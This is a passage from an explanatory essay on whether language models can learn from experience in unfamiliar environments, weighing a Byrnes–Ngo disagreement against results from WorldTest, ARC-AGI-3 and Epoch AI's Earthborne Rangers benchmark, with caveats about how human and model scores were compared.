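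Byrnes had done something like this while helping to design a new type of lidar. He spent a month or two working out his own concepts for how it behaved. After that, if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad effects and start proposing ways around the bad ones. He doubted that an LLM could get the same understanding by keeping notes, because he thought a model could use knowledge from its training in ways it couldn't use text it had just read. A shopkeeper who has spent ten years watching her customers may have a similar advantage over an AI that has read her accounts.

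Ngo replied that this fits his framework. If the task is a month of original research on lidar, AI will need to be a 1-month AGI to do it. On this view, the obstacle is the task's length, which should matter less as AI improves. Byrnes thought LLMs would never overcome the obstacle without new algorithms. We can test which of them is right by seeing whether AI learns from experience in unfamiliar environments.

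Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) developed such a test, WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. They gave 517 people and five AI models 43 small computer worlds, each made of coloured squares and with its own hidden rules. Players could first explore freely and restart whenever they liked. Then they had to predict part of a picture, notice when a rule had changed, or plan how to reach a goal.

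People beat all five models in every world and on every type of task. People restarted at least once in every world and often repeated some of their earlier actions, which is a good way to find out what one change does. Claude 4 Sonnet didn't restart in 31 of the 43 worlds. Models also tended to stick to the rules they had worked out even after seeing evidence against them. A planner with this habit might keep recommending that the café serve breakfast after it had tried that without success.

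But the human score on each problem was the 80th percentile among 20 people, not the average. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure to reduce the influence of people who made little effort. On tasks where an answer could only be right or wrong, people got full marks when just five of the 20 were right. Each model had a single attempt.

These models are now more than a year old, and scores on a similar test, ARC-AGI-3, have risen sharply. The test is a set of games in which players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. When it launched earlier in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. By November, GPT-6.2 scored 100% and the best models from Google and Anthropic scored over 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

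ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail about an earlier model in the same series. That model needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, which matters for Byrnes's argument because it means the model didn't win just by trying everything. It wrote compact notes on how each game worked and used them to plan its moves. But its score depended on the set-up, rising from 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes to 99.9% with OpenAI's system for preserving its earlier reasoning. The human players were also members of the public, not expert tinkerers.

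Most of these games are much shorter than Byrnes's months with the lidar. Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, is a closer test. People take two to four hours to play the part that Epoch AI uses, and may need dozens of attempts to master the game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 attempts.

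Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average done better than the median human player and have occasionally matched the best player. The comparison group was only 13 people, who could each spend up to 60 hours on the game. To measure learning, Epoch AI compared models that had ten attempts with models that had two. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with the extra attempts. Other leading models gained two or three.

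AI can therefore learn from at least some kinds of tinkering, which makes Byrnes's "never" look doubtful. But ten attempts at this game take a person 20 to 40 hours, not months, and the models can restart from the same position each time. The games also have fixed rules and goals. A shopkeeper who raises her prices and loses half her customers can't restart the year to find out whether the higher prices were the cause, and a competitor may have opened nearby before she tries again.
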